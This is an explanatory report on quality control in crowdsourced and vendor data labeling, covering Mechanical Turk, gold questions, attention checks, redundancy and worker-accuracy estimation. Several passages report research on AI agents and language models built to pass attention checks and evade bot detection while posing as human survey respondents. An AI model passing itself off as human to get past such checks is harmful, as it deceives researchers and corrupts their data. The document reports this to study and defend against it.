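# Quality-control failures in crowdsourced and outsourced AI data labeling

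## How labeling work is bought and how it goes wrong

Data labeling is the work of attaching human judgments to photographs, sentences, chatbot answers and other raw material, so that developers can use them to train or test machine-learning models. The simplest judgment is a label, a worker's answer to a question with a small fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. AI developers need far more of these judgments than their own staff can supply, so they buy them. Some post the work on an open marketplace where anyone who registers can take it, which is crowdsourcing. Others outsource it to a vendor, a company that recruits and manages workers and sells the finished data. Whoever posts the work and pays for it is the requester.

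Either way, a developer who already knew the right answers would not need to pay for them, and checking every answer by hand can cost about as much as producing it. So buyers mostly rely on cheaper, indirect measures: how a worker does on a few items with known answers, whether several workers agree, what earlier customers thought of the worker, and how long the work took. How reliable these measures are depends a good deal on what information each party can see.

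### One item, from developer to worker and back

The shortest route ran through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that Amazon opened in 2005. Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, both then at Amazon, walked through it in ACM Queue in 2006 with the question "Is there a dog in this picture?" The requester writes the question, sets a price of one cent or more, decides how many workers should answer, and deposits the money along with Amazon's 10 percent fee. The requester can also demand a qualification, such as a passed test or a good record on earlier items. Workers browse the site, pick the item and answer it. In Barr and Cabrera's example up to five workers answer, nobody answers twice, and once three agree the requester can take their answer and move on. If no answer wins, they added, the question is often ambiguous. (With two possible answers and five workers one side always wins, so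 on a yes/no question the warning sign would have to be a 3–2 split.)

The requester then approved or rejected each answer, and approval released the pay. Amazon did not check the work. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, the company disclaimed any control over quality and any duty to screen workers or requesters, and it stayed out of disputes between them. If a requester did not decide within 30 days, the system approved the work automatically, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). An approval therefore did not always mean that a requester had looked at the answer.

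Requesters and workers on Mechanical Turk knew little about each other. Krista Pawloski, who started on the site in 2008, recalls in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an October 2026 article for In These Times, that requesters used pseudonyms and workers were anonymous both to requesters and to each other. She guessed one client's identity after saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times in a day. She also recalls that requesters could refuse to pay without any oversight. Amazon kept statistics on both requesters and workers, but according to Barr and Cabrera, in 2006 it did not show the requesters' statistics to outsiders. Krystal Kauffman, another worker and organizer, lists mass rejections of finished work and suspensions by faulty algorithms among the site's regular problems. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026),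 she also describes a security rule that could ban people for sharing an internet address with a family member. A quality check can fail by penalizing good work as well as by accepting bad work, and on this site wrongly penalized workers could lose their pay or their accounts.

A vendor adds several pairs of hands. The developer writes guidelines and sends them over with the raw items. The vendor recruits and tests people, a worker labels the item, one or more of the vendor's reviewers look at it, and the developer samples what comes back. Research papers give a fair idea of how this goes:

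- In *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), a project in which people marked personal information in text, only candidates who scored 85 percent or higher could start production work. At least two annotators then handled each item, and a quality team and a layer of quality managers monitored the output.
- For *StarFlow* (2025), which concerns models that turn sketches of workflows into structured output, the buyer used the first of three months as a pilot, with detailed reviews of the vendor's work. Each annotation then went through at least three review stages.
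- The research team behind *SAM 3* (2025), a model that picks out objects in images, checked the vendor's quality staff as well as its annotators. It met the vendor every week and kept a spreadsheet of rulings on odd cases.
- For *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-sounding chatbot answers are in 47 languages, the researchers compared the vendor's annotations with labels from experts and looked for mistakes that kept recurring.

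In all four cases the buyers are describing their own data, and a documented procedure is weak evidence of how many errors it missed.

A developer that buys labels through a vendor sees the finished data and whatever quality reports the vendor passes along. It may not know what the workers earn. For *SAM 3*, the vendor set the hourly wage. For *AIMS.au* (2025), a dataset of corporate statements on modern slavery, the buyers could estimate only that the annotation company received at least $18 per hour of work, not what its workers were paid. The vendor knows each worker's scores. The worker sees the guidelines and the item to be labeled, but may not know the customer's name. Only the worker sees the work being done, unless the vendor records it.

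Labeling vendors sometimes get their workers through another company. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) reports that in early 2024 Scale AI, then one of the few well-known vendors, asked a young staffing firm called Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, because AI developers wanted data for teaching chatbots to code. Car makers have had longer supply chains for years. Their suppliers, and the suppliers' suppliers, each use their own labeling tools, standards and quality controls. According to *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an early mistake can persist through training and validation, and may cause false detections on the road.

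### What developers bought, from 2005 to 2026

Amazon first needed the labor for its own catalog. Its website had many duplicate product pages, and a manager named Venky Harinarayan patented a way to divide such cleanup work into small tasks for a network of people, according to IEEE Spectrum. By 4 November 2005, the Seattle Post-Intelligencer had reported the public launch of Mechanical Turk (Bolt 2005, *Amazon creates Mechanical Turk AI program that asks humans for help*). Machine-learning researchers became important customers. *Feeding the machine* traces the enormous datasets of the early 2010s to the site, where people earned pennies for labeling pictures of dogs and cats. In 2018, Amazon started encouraging people to annotate data for SageMaker, its machine-learning service (Wheatley 2026, *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support*).

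Demand for self-driving car data helped managed vendors grow. Scale AI ran its own platform, Remotasks, where workers used partly automated software to draw boxes around stop signs and traffic cones. The work was still traditional labeling, but buyers now dealt with a company that was responsible for the results instead of dealing directly with the crowd.

After ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, demand shifted toward judgments about language. Developers paid contractors to write model answers and to rank or rate a chatbot's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then use its predictions as rewards when training the chatbot. Rating answers well is harder than identifying dogs in photos, because judging medical advice, for example, takes medical training. Edwin Chen got poor data from suppliers he called "body shops" while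 working at Google, Twitter and Facebook. He later founded Surge AI, a vendor that paid workers around $30 an hour.

Ratings were a crude signal, and models learned superficial tricks, such as telling users that they had made an excellent point. Developers therefore began to order rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring an answer. In one example from OpenAI's medical benchmark, about an unresponsive neighbor, a model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and the rubric has 16 other criteria. Rubric writers told The Verge that refining a single rubric can take ten hours or more.

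The newest product is the task, a prompt that gives a model an objective. It is sold with a grader, which scores the model's attempt using code, tests or a rubric that a model applies. Models practice on tasks in environments, which are simplified copies of real software. In November 2026, the Chinese outlet 硅星人 reported in *AI 数据公司凶猛* that demand had moved from labels to tasks, environments and graders. It also reported that model developers were becoming stricter buyers who calculate the return on a dataset's price, run ablations (training with and without the data to see whether it helps), and blacklist vendors whose data turn out to be bad.

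Prices have changed as much as the product. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys. Mercor, now a large vendor itself, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from developers of foundation models, and pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. Older products still sell, and Chen told The Verge that new forms of training data add to demand for the earlier ones.

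Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026. In early July it had announced that the site would take no new customers from 30 July. In a statement that Slashdot's *Amazon Will Stop Accepting New Customers For Mechanical Turk* quotes from TechCrunch, Amazon said it had decided this after "careful consideration" and planned no new features. It announced the full closure on 25 August in a banner that, by Kauffman's account, only a fraction of users saw, and sent a bulk email two days later. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject the last submissions, and SageMaker customers lost the option of sending work to Mechanical Turk's workers.

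In the banner, Amazon said that it regularly evaluates its services and had decided to close Mechanical Turk "following an assessment". The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason beyond the word "assessment". Workers and reporters have offered their own explanations, mostly to do with newer competitors and AI.

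### Five kinds of failure

A bad answer can reach the buyer for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one it was.

- Honest error: the worker tries and gets it wrong. Someone without medical training approves a chatbot's advice on a drug dose because it reads convincingly.
- Ambiguous instructions: the worker does what the requester wrote, and the requester meant something else. Is there a dog in the picture if the dog is a stuffed toy? Two competent people can disagree, and neither is at fault. The *SAM 3* team's spreadsheet of odd cases was there to settle questions of this sort.
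- Carelessness: the worker is capable and is doing the job, but not paying attention. A worker skims a long message and marks it as free of personal information, missing the phone number in the last line.
- Spam: someone submits work for pay with no real attempt at it, for instance by clicking "yes" on every picture. Internal documents from Scale AI record a good deal of spam.
- Misrepresentation of who or what did the work: a worker rents out an account, or pastes in a chatbot's answer as their own. Amazon's agreement forbade workers to let anyone else use their accounts or to substitute automated methods for their own judgment, though The Next Web cites a 2023 Swiss study in which up to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models for the work.

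A wrong answer alone rarely shows what caused it. In the personal-information project, some annotators answered "No PII Found" on prompts that clearly contained personal information. They may have been careless, misread what the guidelines counted as personal information, or spammed the quickest option. If the guideline was unclear, a vendor that dismisses them loses decent workers without fixing the cause of the errors.

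Misrepresentation differs from the other failures because the answer may be correct. If a developer pays for human opinions to correct a model and gets another model's opinions instead, it has not received what it paid for, and an accuracy test may never reveal the substitution.

### Random and systematic error

The five causes produce two patterns of error. Random errors are unrelated slips, such as one worker missing the dog in a picture and another hitting the wrong key on a different picture. Systematic errors share a cause and skew the labels in the same direction.

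Suppose each worker gets a yes/no question wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of five workers is wrong only when at least three of them get the same item wrong, which happens about 5.8 percent of the time. With nine workers, the figure falls to about 2 percent. But if the guidelines never mention toys and every worker wrongly counts a stuffed dog as a dog, the majority will be wrong no matter how many workers label the item.

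The same holds for ratings on a scale. Write worker i's rating as x_i = t + b + e_i, where t is the score the answer deserves, b is a bias shared by all the workers, and e_i is that worker's own error, with mean zero and variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of n ratings is t + b plus an error with variance σ²/n. Buying more ratings shrinks that error toward zero but doesn't change b. If raters as a group slightly overrate confident prose, its average rating will be too high, and a model trained on those ratings will learn to sound confident.

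Carelessness tends to cause random errors, while ambiguous instructions tend to cause systematic ones because every worker reads the same wording. Honest mistakes can be random, such as a momentary lapse, or systematic, such as a misconception that most people hold. A majority of honest workers can outvote spammers who click at random, but several spammers who all click "yes" will agree with one another and may look reliable. Workers who consult the same chatbot are likely to repeat its mistakes. Random errors cancel out only if the buyer pays for additional answers per item.

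A check that catches one failure can miss another, so evaluating any check means asking what it observes, what it assumes, and what happens when workers adapt to it. The 85 percent entrance score, for example, measures how a candidate did on one occasion, before production work began. Using it as a guarantee assumes that the same person will do the later work with the same effort. Candidates who want the job badly enough could share the answers or have a friend take the test, and the vendor's records would still show 85 percent.

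## Gold questions with known answers

An entrance test measures a worker's performance only on the day they take it. A requester can check the same worker weeks later with gold questions, which are items whose correct answers the requester already knows. The requester mixes them into the real work so that the worker cannot tell which is which. Software then compares each reply to a gold question with the stored answer, or key.

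The answer key comes from outside the crowd, so a gold question with a picture of a toy dog can reveal the stuffed-dog mistake even when every worker makes it. But the requester has to think of toys first, and one who had would probably have covered them in the guidelines.

### Screening before and during a job

In the dog-picture example, the requester settles the right answer for, say, 60 pictures. A newcomer starts with a short quiz made up only of these gold pictures, and the software admits anyone who reaches the pass mark. After that, each page of ten pictures has one gold picture in a random position, and the software keeps a running score for each worker. If the score drops too far, the worker gets no more pages. The requester can then throw out that worker's recent labels and pay someone else to redo them.

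Some requesters also tell workers which gold questions they missed and why. This helps honest workers who misread the guidelines, but it also reveals that those questions were tests, so the requester can't usefully reuse them to test the same workers.

How the software computes the running score affects how quickly it detects a drop in a worker's accuracy. Suppose a worker gets 38 of the first 40 gold questions right and then starts clicking at random. If the software removes anyone whose lifetime score falls below 80 percent, removing this worker will take about 20 more gold questions on average. With one gold question in every ten items, the requester will collect about 180 random labels in that time. A score based on only the last ten gold questions would typically fall below 80 percent after about six. But over so few questions, a worker who is right 90 percent of the time will score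 below eight out of ten about 7 percent of the time by chance.

### What a good gold set needs, and why it costs money

David Oleson and colleagues, in *Programmatic Gold* (2011), set out requirements for gold questions on crowdsourced jobs:

- The set should be small, because somebody has to find each item and settle its answer, and the requester pays workers to answer questions that add nothing to the dataset.
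- Workers should rarely see the same question twice. Someone who remembers a picture can answer without looking at it.
- The answer should be beyond dispute, or careful workers will fail.
- The keys should cover the answer options evenly. If four out of five gold pictures have no dog, a worker who always clicks "no" scores four out of five.
- Gold should closely resemble the real items. If the gold pictures are noticeably sharper than the others, workers can take care over those and rush the rest.

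The first requirement conflicts with the other four. A worker who labels 1,000 pictures, one in ten of them gold, answers 100 gold questions. With a set of 60, at least 40 are repeats. The requester can write more gold questions, test less often, or cap each worker at about 600 pictures. Getting undisputed answers also costs money, since two or more experts may need to look at each item. Balancing the set takes more work when one answer is rare. If one picture in 50 contains a dog, finding 30 dog pictures for the gold set means looking through about 1,500 pictures.

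Balancing the gold questions can also make them less like the real work. In that job, 100 items would include ten gold pictures, five of them with dogs, and 90 real pictures with about two dogs between them. Roughly three out of four dogs a worker sees would be tests. An observant worker could learn to slow down at the sight of a dog, and the gold score would then be a poor measure of how many dogs that worker misses in ordinary pictures.

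A similar problem arises when a requester keeps only gold questions with undisputed answers, because this tends to remove the hard items that real work includes. Suppose 80 percent of the real items are easy and the rest are hard, and a worker gets 95 percent of the easy items and 60 percent of the hard ones right. That worker will score about 95 percent on easy gold but 88 percent on the job.

Oleson and colleagues reduced the cost of gold questions by generating them with a program. The program starts with an item whose answer the requester trusts and alters it so that the correct answer changes in a known way. The researchers chose alterations that matched common worker mistakes, so a worker who missed a question could get an explanation of that mistake.

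Marking personal information in text would suit this method. Experts confirm that 50 messages contain no personal information, and a program inserts invented phone numbers, names and addresses at various points. Twenty variants of each message make 1,000 gold questions. The requester gets variety and can choose how often each answer is correct, while paying experts to read only 50 messages. But if every invented phone number has the same format, workers may learn to recognize it. An inserted number may also be easier to spot than the ones people really write. The method also tests only for errors that somebody thought to program.

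Requesters also can't rely on gold questions staying secret. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020) that colluding workers can identify a limited gold set, even when a program generates the questions.

### What a pass mark lets through

Suppose a newcomer must get at least four out of five yes/no gold questions right. Let p be the chance that this person answers any one question correctly, and assume that the questions are independent. The chance of getting all five right is p⁵. The chance of missing exactly one is 5p⁴(1 − p), because any of the five could be the one missed. So:

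P(pass) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

For someone guessing, p is 0.5 and the formula gives a 6/32, or about 19 percent, chance of passing. A mediocre worker who is right 70 percent of the time passes 53 percent of the time, and a worker who is right 90 percent of the time passes 92 percent of the time.

How much this helps depends on who applies. If 100 applicants include 20 guessers, 40 people with 70 percent accuracy and 40 with 90 percent, their average accuracy is 74 percent. About 62 of them would pass, including four guessers and 21 of the 70-percent workers, and those who pass would average 81 percent.

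Longer quizzes separate people better. Here the pass mark stays at 80 percent:

| Gold questions | Pass mark | Guesser passes | 70%-accurate worker passes | 90%-accurate worker passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 53% | 92% |
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 38% | 93% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 24% | 96% |
| 50 | 40 | about 0.001% | 8% | 99% |

With 20 questions, the same 100 applicants would yield about 48 workers with an average accuracy of 86 percent. At five cents an answer, the quiz costs a dollar per applicant, including those who fail. That adds 2 percent to the cost of a worker who goes on to label 1,000 items, but it doubles the cost of one who labels 20 and leaves, as workers on an open marketplace are free to do. The quiz also uses up a third of a 60-question gold set before the real work starts.

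Requiring a perfect score on five questions cuts a guesser's chance of passing to 3 percent and cuts the chance for a worker who is right 70 percent of the time to 17 percent, but it also turns away 41 percent of workers who are right 90 percent of the time. Retakes let more guessers through. A guesser who gets four attempts at the original quiz, with new questions each time, has a 56 percent chance of passing at least once. Someone with several accounts can make those attempts even if retakes aren't allowed.

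Repeated testing during the job can exclude many honest workers. If the requester applies the four-out-of-five rule to each new batch of five gold questions and bans anyone who fails once, a worker who is 90 percent accurate has a 57 percent chance of being banned within the first ten batches. It is safer to let the score accumulate before acting on it, but the score is still a rough estimate of accuracy. Someone who gets 18 of 20 gold questions right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. With 90 out of 100, the range narrows to about 83 to 94 percent.

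### Attention checks test only whether someone is reading

Survey researchers use a related tool, the attention check, which people often confuse with gold questions. It asks for a response that anyone who reads the question can give. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* describes two common forms: instructed items, which tell the respondent which option to select, and bogus items, such as "All my friends are mermaids". The paper surveyed Mechanical Turk samples in organizational journals and found reported use of attention checks in only 22.8 percent of them.

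A gold question is a sample of the job, so answering it takes the same skill. A worker with no medical training can pass an attention check such as "select strongly disagree" and then approve a dangerous drug dose on the next screen. Attention checks are useful against spam and carelessness, and they are much easier to write than gold questions, but they don't show whether the worker can do the job.

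They also measure attention only roughly. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, which describes a large survey dataset, reports that 4 percent of respondents failed the first attention check and 24 percent of those who reached the second failed that one. The paper takes this as a sign that the checks removed inattentive people, and perhaps they did. But the second check's failure rate was six times as high, even though everyone who took it had passed the first, which suggests that the wording or its place in the survey mattered a lot.

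*A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) looks at an earlier experiment that gave each respondent four attention checks in random order. Results on the four checks were only modestly correlated. Inattentive people can pass by luck, and attentive people can fail by misreading a question or clicking the wrong button. The people who pass may therefore differ from the truly attentive, and the resulting bias can be large and go in either direction.

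In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) tested how much bad data ordinary screening leaves behind by giving people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other, so the answers should correlate negatively across a sample. Most pairs correlated negatively on two other platforms, Connect and Prolific. Among 400 Mechanical Turk workers, 26 of the 27 pairs correlated positively, which happens when many people choose the same option for every statement.

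Kay then removed everyone who answered faster than two seconds per item, gave the same response to more than half the items in a row, or failed at least two of four instructed items. This removed 47 percent of the sample, and 18 pairs still correlated positively. He repeated the study with 600 workers who had completed more than 500 tasks and had good approval records. The same screens removed 61 percent of them, leaving seven pairs with positive correlations. Kay deliberately chose lenient screens that an average researcher might use, so stricter ones could have worked better but would have left an even smaller sample.

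### Whether experienced workers learn the checks

*Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a 2019 study of Mechanical Turk's worker pool, found that 81.2 percent of the standard sample passed all four attention checks, against 78.6 percent of inexperienced workers. The gap was small even though researchers have reused the same trick questions for years, giving regular survey takers many chances to learn them. Kay's experienced workers failed his screens more often than his open sample did, but two of the three screens measured speed and repetition, which nobody can pass by recognizing a question.

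Workers show some signs of answering certain questions more carefully than others. The only pair in Kay's open sample that didn't correlate positively was about whether people considered themselves Democrats or Republicans. Kay suspects that workers took more care with it because they thought it might qualify them for future studies, or because the capital letters drew their attention. Either would be a problem for a gold question that stands out from the items around it.

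Research on AI agents, which are programs that can operate a website for someone, gives better evidence that knowing a check defeats it. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests for telling agents from people, including an attention check. Independent experts who did not know the tests built six agents to get past them, and the researchers' five best tests caught those agents every time. Another designer had full knowledge of the survey and could practice on it, and that designer's final agent was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about eight for a human, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. The researchers advise varying the tests and developing new ones. The same advice makes sense for gold questions, because workers who know the answers in advance can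 pass without expensive software.

### Language models pass attention checks

Language models read and follow instructions very well, so passing an attention check doesn't show that a respondent is a person paying attention. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, found that an AI respondent passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials on 20 different attention checks. Weaker models can pass too. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, found that three small models that anyone can download passed the attention checks in every run they completed on a test survey.

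Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a 2026 study funded by the survey company Prolific. The study's detection tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, and about 16 percent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Andrew Gordon, the lead author and a Prolific employee, thinks the flagged answers came mostly from scripted bots rather than chatbots, because the answers were poor and the chatbots he tested beat humans on nearly every quality measure. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine the tool. Zhang and colleagues got higher figures with their own tests, from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on a Mechanical Turk sample, though some of the respondents they flagged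 may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers.

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that passing an isolated check is much easier than lasting on a managed platform, which also tracks accounts, devices and behavior over time. Gordon is a co-author, and Rothschild has advised Prolific. If this argument is right, fully automated accounts should be rare on such platforms, but a model could still easily pass the attention check itself.

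Gold questions also don't catch a worker who hands everything to a model that can do the job. The model answers them correctly, as a skilled worker would, so that worker could end up with the best score on the project.

### Where there is no agreed key

Gold works well for questions like whether a picture contains a dog. It gets harder to use as the right answer becomes less certain.

If the requester marks one yes/no answer incorrectly in the five-question quiz, the 90-percent worker's chance of passing falls from 92 to 69 percent, while the guesser's stays at 19 percent. With two wrong answers in the key, a perfect worker scores three out of five and always fails, while the guesser still passes 19 percent of the time. If the software also explains "mistakes" to workers, it will teach the wrong answers to everyone who stays.

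Test writers make such errors easily. Kay originally had a 28th contradictory pair, "I seldom feel blue" and "I am generally a happy person," until he saw from the answers on Connect that the two mean much the same thing. He had also included two gibberish statements, expecting careful people's answers to them to be unrelated, but careful people gave both the same answer, and the correlation on Connect was 0.99. Zhang and colleagues were similarly surprised when more than 16 percent of the people who took their survey in person failed some of the tests. Without the in-person group, the researchers could have mistaken such people for machines.

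Requesters can test gold questions on a few trusted people before using them to judge workers. During the job, they should review any gold question that otherwise high-scoring workers keep missing, and give workers a way to dispute it. If the answer key turns out to be wrong, requesters should correct it and restore the scores and pay that workers lost because of it.

Subjective items, such as whether a chatbot's reply is rude, are more difficult because there may be no correct answer for the key to record. A requester can use the most common opinion as the key, but the quiz will then remove people who hold a minority view. The remaining workers will agree with each other more, and the data will understate how much people disagree. Requesters can avoid most of this by using only extreme cases, such as a reply that calls the user an idiot. Those cases can show whether a worker understands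 the scale and is reading the replies, but not whose judgment is better on a reply that is merely curt.

A requester can also accept a range of answers, such as anything within one point of the key on a five-point scale. If the key is 3, then 2, 3 and 4 all count as correct, and a guesser is right 60 percent of the time. The chance of guessing at least four of five such questions correctly is 34 percent, compared with 0.7 percent if only an exact match counts, so this fairer key requires a longer test to screen out guessers.

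Some tasks have no single correct answer. Two doctors can write quite different replies to the same patient, both good, so a requester can't grade either by comparing it with a stored reply. Gold questions can still test the people who review such work. The requester takes a sound reply, changes the drug dose to a dangerous one, and checks whether the reviewer notices. Developers can test automated graders in much the same way, with deliberately flawed solutions. Catching the wrong dose shows that a reviewer can catch that kind of error, but not that they can tell a good reply from a mediocre one.

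## Giving the same item to several workers

A requester without an answer key can still compare workers with one another. Redundancy means giving one item to several workers and combining their answers, most simply by majority vote.

Recall that five independent workers, each right 80 percent of the time on a yes/no question, produce a correct majority about 94 percent of the time. For any odd number n of workers, each with accuracy p, the formula is:

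P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of workers who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k workers from n.

| Accuracy of each worker | 3 workers | 5 workers | 11 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

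In the bottom row, each extra worker makes the majority less accurate. A crowd's overall accuracy is rarely below 50 percent, but its accuracy on particular items easily can be. Suppose workers are 90 percent accurate on five pictures out of six, and 30 percent accurate on the sixth because it shows a stuffed dog. Their overall accuracy is still 80 percent, but a majority of five is right only 85 percent of the time. With eleven workers the figure falls slightly, because the majority in a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong about the stuffed dogs.

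A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best worker in the group. If three workers are 60, 75 and 90 percent accurate, their majority is right 85.5 percent of the time. The requester would get more accurate labels by relying on the third worker alone, but would need to know which worker that is.

### What early experiments found

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, collected 21,690 labels on Mechanical Turk for $25.82. Ten workers labeled each item in five language tasks that experts had already labeled. In one task, workers rated how strongly a news headline expressed emotions such as anger, fear and joy. The researchers averaged the ratings of two workers, then three, and so on, to find how many were needed to agree with the experts as closely as one expert agreed with the others. The average was four. Two were enough for anger, disgust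 and sadness, but surprise required nine, and even ten workers fell short of an expert on fear.

The other tasks had more definite answers. When ten workers voted on whether one sentence followed from another, the result matched the experts' label 89.7 percent of the time. Votes on the meaning of "president" in 177 passages differed from the expert label only once. In that case, nine of the ten workers disagreed with the expert, who had mistakenly labeled the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

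But a requester who buys five labels per item can label fewer items on the same budget. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied this tradeoff by simulation in *Get Another Label?*. They took 12 public datasets, reversed labels at random to imitate workers of a given accuracy, and trained a classifier on the result. In a dataset of mushrooms, when labels were 60 percent accurate, relabeling the same 100 mushrooms produced a better classifier than labeling new ones, even when the new mushrooms themselves were free. When labels were 80 percent accurate and the set had 50 mushrooms, labeling new ones produced a better classifier.

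Items often cost money because someone has to take a photograph or write a prompt. When a new item cost three times as much as a label and labels were 60 percent accurate, buying five labels per item beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

The researchers also tried choosing which items to relabel. Relabeling the items on which workers disagreed wasted labels on a few contested items and never returned to those where everyone had made the same mistake. When three workers who are each 60 percent accurate agree on a yes/no question, they are still wrong about 23 percent of the time, if both answers are equally common. A better rule combined the uncertainty left by the votes with the uncertainty of models trained on the data so far. It raised the classifiers' average accuracy to 79.5 percent, compared with 73.7 percent when the extra labels were spread evenly across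 all items.

These simulated workers all made mistakes independently of one another. Sheng and colleagues expected real workers' errors to be correlated, and listed this as a limitation of their study.

### Estimating the answers and the workers together

A majority vote counts a careful worker and a careless one equally. To weight them properly, a requester needs to know how accurate each one is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate this without knowing the right answers. They developed the method for patient records, where observers make errors and the true response may be unavailable. Requesters later adopted it for crowdsourced labels.

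It describes each worker by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each label for each true answer. For dog pictures, two numbers are enough: how often the worker says "dog" when there is one, and how often when there isn't. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Guess every answer, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, work out each worker's confusion matrix from them, and count how common each answer is.
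3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer for each item.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, so that a picture with a 78 percent chance of showing a dog counts as 0.78 of a dog picture. Stop when the numbers settle.

Suppose workers A, B and C label the same 1,000 pictures, half of which contain dogs, and C says "dog" far too often. The requester sees only the labels. The table shows the estimates of the workers' rates after the first pass, which relies on the majority vote, and after many passes. If the votes fall in exactly the proportions that the workers' true rates imply, the estimates settle at those true rates.

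| Worker | Says "dog" when there is one: first estimate | Settled estimate | Says "dog" when there isn't: first estimate | Settled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 90% | 6% | 10% |
| B | 81% | 80% | 9% | 20% |
| C | 93% | 90% | 52% | 60% |

In 90 of the pictures, A says "no dog" while B and C say "dog", so the majority vote is "dog". Half of all pictures have dogs, and by the final estimates A misses 10 percent of them, B spots 80 percent and C spots 90 percent. The case for a dog is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.036. The case against, calculated the same way from the workers' answers on pictures without dogs, is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.054. The probability of a dog is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.054), or 40 percent, so the method changes the label to "no dog". Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and here the probability is still 78 percent after the first pass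 and 71 percent after the second.

In this example, the majority vote gets 889 pictures right and the method gets 907. A alone would get 900. The gain is modest, and most of it comes from learning that A's labels should count for more than C's.

Confusion matrices can also come from gold questions. Snow and colleagues used expert-labeled items to estimate each worker's labeling habits and weighted the votes accordingly. Across panels of two to ten workers, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on a task about the order of events.

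The matrices contain more information than an accuracy score. Suppose one picture in 50 contains a dog. A worker who clicks "no" every time is 98 percent accurate but provides no information. If another worker misreads the instructions and answers every question backwards, the requester can reverse the answers and get a perfect set, even though the worker's accuracy is 0 percent. Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010), in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, argued that existing methods misjudged workers because they didn't distinguish this kind of correctable bias from error that can't be corrected. Their algorithm separates the two and gives each worker a single quality score, which can also give more weight to more serious mistakes. They warned that "redundancy is not a panacea", partly because buying many labels for every item is expensive.

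This correction works only if some workers, not all, share the bias. If almost all of them label stuffed dogs as dogs against the guidelines, the combined labels will contain the same error, and a worker who follows the guidelines will look biased. The method also assumes that, among items with the same true answer, one worker's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

### Measuring agreement

Buyers often ask a vendor for the inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how often workers give the same answer to the same item. The simplest version is the percentage of items on which two workers agree. This percentage can be misleadingly high when one answer is common, because two workers who click "no" nearly every time will agree on most items even if neither looks at them.

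Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p_o be the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each worker uses each label. Then:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two workers agree on 90 of 100 pictures. If each says "dog" half the time, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.80. If each says "dog" only 10 percent of the time, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent, and kappa falls to 0.44. For larger groups, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and allows for missing answers.

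High agreement is a sign that workers interpret the question the same way, but it is weak evidence that they are right. On a question with two equally common answers, two independent workers who are each 80 percent accurate agree 68 percent of the time and have a kappa of only 0.36, yet a majority vote among five such workers is right 94 percent of the time.

### When several workers use the same source

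Now suppose that three of the five workers paste in the same chatbot's answer, and that the chatbot is also right 80 percent of the time. Those three votes are a majority, so the chatbot's answer always wins. The requester has paid for five labels, but the result is right 80 percent of the time, the same as a single label. If only two workers paste, the result is right 89.6 percent of the time, the same as with three independent workers.

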